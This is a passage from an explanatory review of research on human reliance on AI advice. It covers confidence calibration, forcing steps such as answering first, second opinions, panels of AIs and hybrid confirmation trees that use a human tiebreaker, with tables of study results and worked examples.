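Most of the figures above come from answer keys or simulated readers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested their method on people. Five online workers read answers to trivia questions from Mistral-7B before and after its training, and accepted or rejected each one. The researchers excluded questions to which the workers already knew the answer:

| | Before training | After training |
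|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |

People accepted far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, which is what calibration training is supposed to achieve. Some of the improvement may come from "I don't know" replies, which gave people no answer to accept. Those replies would still be useful to someone who could look elsewhere.

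But the test included only 37 right answers from each version, so it could have missed a drop of 15 percentage points in how often people accepted them. The version before training was a raw text predictor, not a finished chatbot, so a commercial product might have less room to improve.

The workers also thought the answers came from a teammate in a trivia game. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to better-calibrated wording, but not how much they defer to an AI that uses it. People tend to think machines are more confident than equally accurate humans, so a hedge from a chatbot might lower their trust less than the same hedge from a teammate.

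Band and colleagues ran a larger human test with a narrower purpose. Online workers read paragraphs about 1,008 trivia questions from three versions of Llama 2 7B. They reported how much confidence each paragraph expressed in its main answer and whether that answer was right:

| Version of the model | Main answer right | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to be accurate | 59.6% | 0.404 |
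| Trained on paragraphs with stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The workers' instructions explain much of the gap between the first row and the other two. Band and colleagues asked them to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. The first version rarely expressed any doubt, so a literal reader would be 100% sure of its answers. Those answers were right 59.6% of the time, so being 100% sure of them almost guarantees an error of 0.404. The test shows that the retrained model's statements were fairly accurate and that people could understand them. But nobody had to decide whether to follow the advice, so the test can't show whether people would accept fewer wrong answers.

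The full training also did not make the main answers more accurate. As with the edited explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested, better calibration would therefore mainly help readers who could check another source or put off the decision when the model was unsure.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) suggests that accurate probabilities may not be enough to change people's decisions. Its experiments used an AI classifier, which sorts cases into categories instead of writing answers. People's decisions followed the classifier's predictions more closely only when the researchers adjusted the calibrated probabilities using prospect theory, a theory of how people make choices under risk. Part of the theory is that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. People's stated trust in the classifier didn't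 change.

That result poses a problem for developers. If people treat a stated 90% as though it were 80%, a chatbot that is 90% sure might have to state a higher number for people to give its answer the right weight, but it would then mislead anyone who took the number at face value.

Accurate probabilities may not be the best way to teach people either. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people practised recognising blast cells, a type of immature blood cell, with an AI's predictions before taking a final test. Their own calibration improved only if they had practised with the worse-calibrated AI, and they became little or no better at telling the cells apart. Perhaps that AI's errors happened to offset the learners' own. The study measured how well people judged their own answers, so it doesn't show that a badly calibrated adviser leads to better decisions.

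### Doubts that readers miss and errors that models miss

Even a model that expresses doubt at the right moments may not convey that doubt to readers. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated how accurate a statement was before and after reading a language model's response to it. Most of the ways models challenged false statements did not reliably convey that the statements were inaccurate. The researchers tested two likely reasons: models often disagree indirectly, and they mix disagreement with affirmation. A gardener who reads "Planting in August is a great way to get ahead, though bulbs often do better in cooler soil" may remember only the first half. Marking doubtful words on the screen doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), it made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at spotting its errors.

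Models are often unsure of answers that are right, which is a problem even for readers who notice every hedge. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had a discrimination score of 0.71, which is typical of published results. To cut its errors to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even with a score of 0.85, the top of the range they found, it would have to withhold about 28%.

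Yona and colleagues therefore want models to hedge doubtful answers instead of withholding them. This keeps the right answers available, but readers who reject every hedged answer would lose as many right answers as if the model had withheld them. To benefit, they would have to check hedged answers, which takes time.

Yona and colleagues recommend using "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Judging its own consistency should be easier for a model than telling truth from error, because consistency depends only on the model. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and most readers will take "I am confident" to mean that the answer is probably right.

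Calibrated confidence could still be valuable when an AI disagrees with several people. Suppose the gardener asks two-option questions on which the chatbot has a 90% chance of being right half of the time and a 60% chance the other half. Three neighbours are each right 65% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent. This is how often the gardener would be right when all three neighbours contradict the chatbot:

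| What the gardener does | Right choices |
|---|---|
| Follows the chatbot every time, because it always sounds sure | 32% |
| Follows the neighbours every time | 68% |
| Follows the chatbot when it states 90% and the neighbours when it states 60% | 74% |

Most of the benefit comes from no longer following the chatbot on questions where it has only a 60% chance of being right, because about two-thirds of these disagreements arise on such questions. Knowing the chatbot's confidence adds only 6 percentage points compared with always following the neighbours. The gain would be smaller if the gardener underrated the neighbours' agreement, as people usually do.

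Calibration could also make people defer more. In the experiments with witnesses, people trusted those whose confidence matched their accuracy, and they would have good reason to trust such a chatbot too. But calibration on one subject may not extend to another. Someone who learns from trivia questions that "90% sure" is reliable might believe the same words about a medicine, a subject on which Band and colleagues' model was right only 39% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.34. With an obviously overconfident chatbot, that person would have learned to be careful.

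Feedback would help people tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones, but they often don't get any. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who learned the right answers relied more on accurate chatbots than on inaccurate ones. But participants were just as likely to be persuaded by a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right four times. This suggests that people without timely feedback may keep relying on a bad adviser.

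The same study found that chatbots with a mixed record persuaded people more often than human advisers who gave helpful advice. The chatbots may have argued better, but people that willing to follow an unreliable AI would benefit greatly from one that said when it was unsure, if they took that uncertainty into account.

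## Would presenting advice differently do more?

People who design a chatbot's interface or decide how a clinic uses AI can change when advice appears and what appears beside it without retraining the model. A good change would lead users to accept wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often. Making them warier of everything an AI recommends makes them reject more right advice too.

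In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They rejected about 39% of its wrong advice, but also 28% of its right advice. Because right advice was three times as common, about two-thirds of their rejections were mistakes. The researchers also compared several displays of the advice, and found that the display changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told right advice from wrong. With one display, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and rejected 35.4%.

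### Answering first

If the gardener writes down "100 bulbs" before opening the chatbot, there is something to compare its answer with. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 148 student teachers at a Chinese university. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An AI recommendation matched the experts' choice in six scenarios and contained a deliberate error in the other six. Half of the students answered before seeing each recommendation and could then revise, while the rest saw it first:

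| | Answered first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Copied misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Fully right despite misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Fully right with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Having students answer before they saw the advice nearly halved the copying of misleading advice. When the advice was good, answering first lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point, though the results are compatible with a drop of up to 40% in the odds of a right answer. Students who answered first abandoned a fully right answer in only 10.3% of the scenarios with misleading advice, so most of the remaining copying came from students who had already made a mistake.

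An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness testimony. In the last case, the AI's verdict contradicted the testimony. Of those who judged that case before seeing the verdict, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group saw the wrong verdict and could revise, only 43.2% gave the right answer, which was not reliably better than the 34.2% among people who saw the AI's verdict first and then confirmed or changed it.

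Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong verdict, but many chose a "medium" probability of guilt, including 32 of the 74 who had judged first. Wrong advice can therefore lead people away from the right answer even if they don't adopt the wrong one. Yan's students had no middle option, which may be one reason they kept their first answers more often.

### Making people stop and think

Answering first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and pauses to catch mistakes.

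Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. The three steps gave similar results, which the table combines:

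| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

People followed wrong advice less often but were no more accurate overall, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. The forcing steps also made the system seem more complex, and the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might therefore choose one that leads people to accept more of the AI's errors.

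Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't. That was true for the whole task, which included choosing a good replacement, but the two groups gained almost equally at picking the ingredient to replace.

Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a test with 373 participants in which three such steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on how participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. The gardener can quickly check a chatbot's arithmetic on bulb spacing, but can't find out just by pausing whether a new variety survives wet winters.

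Warnings are less burdensome than forced pauses, but their results are also mixed. In the first two of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people followed wrong advice less often after learning the AI's error rate or reading a general warning. In the third, a general warning didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions, though it made them less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone.

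### Showing a human opinion beside the AI's

Another approach is to show someone else's answer next to the AI's, which might help people notice the AI's mistakes. In the film review experiments by Lu and colleagues, second opinions made people less likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. In the second experiment, two of the four versions with a second opinion reliably lowered accuracy.

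The poor quality of those opinions may be part of the reason. Lu and colleagues chose the people by how often they agreed with the AI, and one set disagreed with it on about 70% of the reviews. Since the AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, someone who disagreed with it on 14 could have been right on at most 11. A better-informed second person might have helped.

In a third experiment, 336 workers saw a second opinion only if they asked for it. Across all workers, the trade-off remained. But workers who asked at least once followed less wrong advice than comparable workers without the option, and they didn't reject more right advice. This happened only when the available opinions mostly agreed with the AI. People who ask for a second opinion may be more careful to begin with, so the result is promising but tentative.

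### Asking several AIs

The other advisers could also be AIs. In the first study in *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 online workers in Japan predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Each worker answered 50 questions, saw predictions and reasons from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Every AI was right 70% of the time.

Advice from three AIs raised average accuracy on the income task from 70.6% to 73.7% and median accuracy on the dating task from 64% to 68%, but made no reliable difference to predictions about reoffending. Advice from five AIs did not reliably beat advice from one on any task. If the AIs had made independent errors, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But they had all learned from the same 500 examples, so they presumably shared many mistakes.

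Unanimity had a large effect. This is how often people abandoned their own answer when the majority of a three-AI panel contradicted it:

| Task | Majority right: all three agreed | Majority right: two against one | Majority wrong: all three agreed | Majority wrong: two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

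A single dissenting AI roughly halved people's acceptance of the majority's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Dissenters had a similar effect in Asch's experiments with human majorities. People showed no sign of being able to tell when a unanimous panel was wrong, though the figures for those panels are rough because they varied widely between participants.

When five AIs split three to two, accuracy did not improve, and people became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks. The researchers attribute this to confusion, but some hesitation was reasonable because a three-to-two majority among independent, equally accurate advisers is no stronger evidence than one adviser's opinion. People still seem to have given the majority too little weight, since they switched to its answer in 21% to 30% of disagreements, compared with 33% to 54% for a single AI. The questions that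 split the panel may also have been harder.

The researchers describe the effect of unanimity as pressure to conform, and a few participants said they felt they had to go along, but most of the influence probably came from participants treating the AIs' answers as evidence. Average ratings of felt pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and only one of the nine groups showed a reliable link between feeling more pressure and switching more often. In a second study, giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not change how much people relied on them.

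### Letting a second person break ties

The changes so far all leave one person to decide whether the AI is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares that arrangement with a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The last column below shows what happens if one person sees the AI's advice and responds as people did on average in the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, adopting 34% of right advice that contradicts them and rejecting 80% of wrong advice:

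| First person and AI | Questions out of 100 | Right with a tiebreaker | Right with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 14 | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 24 | 16.8 | 8.2 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82.6 | 75.4 |

The tree is a majority vote that calls the third voter only when the first two disagree, here on 38 questions out of 100. If people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, its accuracy is

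$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a$$

Berger and colleagues applied the tree to ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and the risk of rearrest. It beat AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. Four of the datasets also included a total of 16 versions of AI advice with explanations. The tree was better than 11 of these, about equal to two and worse than three. The three that did better all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right only 51% of the time.

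The tree does better because people follow the AI more often when it's right. When the AI rightly contradicted the first person, the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time, whereas people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time. The tree does worse when the AI wrongly contradicts the first person. The tiebreaker then sided with the AI 53% of the time, probably because people often misjudge the same cases as an AI, compared with 20% for people receiving advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gain outweighed the loss.

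Berger and colleagues give two reasons why advice does worse. People are too reluctant to change their minds, and they can't tell right advice from wrong well enough. In the example above, people could overcome their reluctance by always following the AI, which would make them right 80% of the time. But if they remained as poor at telling right advice from wrong as the rates of 34% and 20% imply, their accuracy could not exceed about 80.4% under the researchers' model, however willing they were to change their minds. To match the tree while still accepting 20% of wrong advice, they would have to accept 64% of right advice instead of 34%.

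The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the tree uses a second person on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A fairer test would also give the person receiving advice a colleague to consult. The tree did slightly worse than AI advice when the second person, who breaks the tie, was among the least accurate third, so a clinic would do best to save its most accurate doctors for the disputed cases.

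A very accurate AI should outvote both people. By the log-odds rule, two people who are each right 70% of the time outweigh an AI only if it is right less than about 84% of the time. If the AI in the example were right 90% of the time, the tree would be right 87% of the time, so it would be less accurate than the AI alone. A hospital might still prefer the tree because a person approves every decision.

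### Which changes keep opinions independent?

Of these arrangements, only the tree bases the decision on human judgments that the AI hasn't influenced. Answering first also produces such judgments, but someone has to record them before people revise. If the AI were wrong, a manager who collected only the revised answers would count part of its mistake again with each employee. Waiting, clicking a button or reading a warning doesn't create an independent answer, and a panel of AIs adds no human opinion.

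In Lu and colleagues' study, the people who gave second opinions had also judged the reviews without the AI, so their opinions were independent. But the decision-maker saw the second opinion and the AI's answer at the same time and had to weigh them against each other.

Even the tree might lose some independence in practice. Berger and colleagues paired up people who had already answered alone, so none of them knew they were breaking a tie. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and someone who knew the colleague's habits might guess which side each had taken. Including some undisputed cases would help to hide the disagreement, but would take more work. People might also consult a chatbot privately before giving an answer that is meant to be independent. The gardener has the same problem on a smaller scale, and can partly avoid it by asking what the neighbours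 think, and whether they have already asked a chatbot, before mentioning the chatbot's answer.
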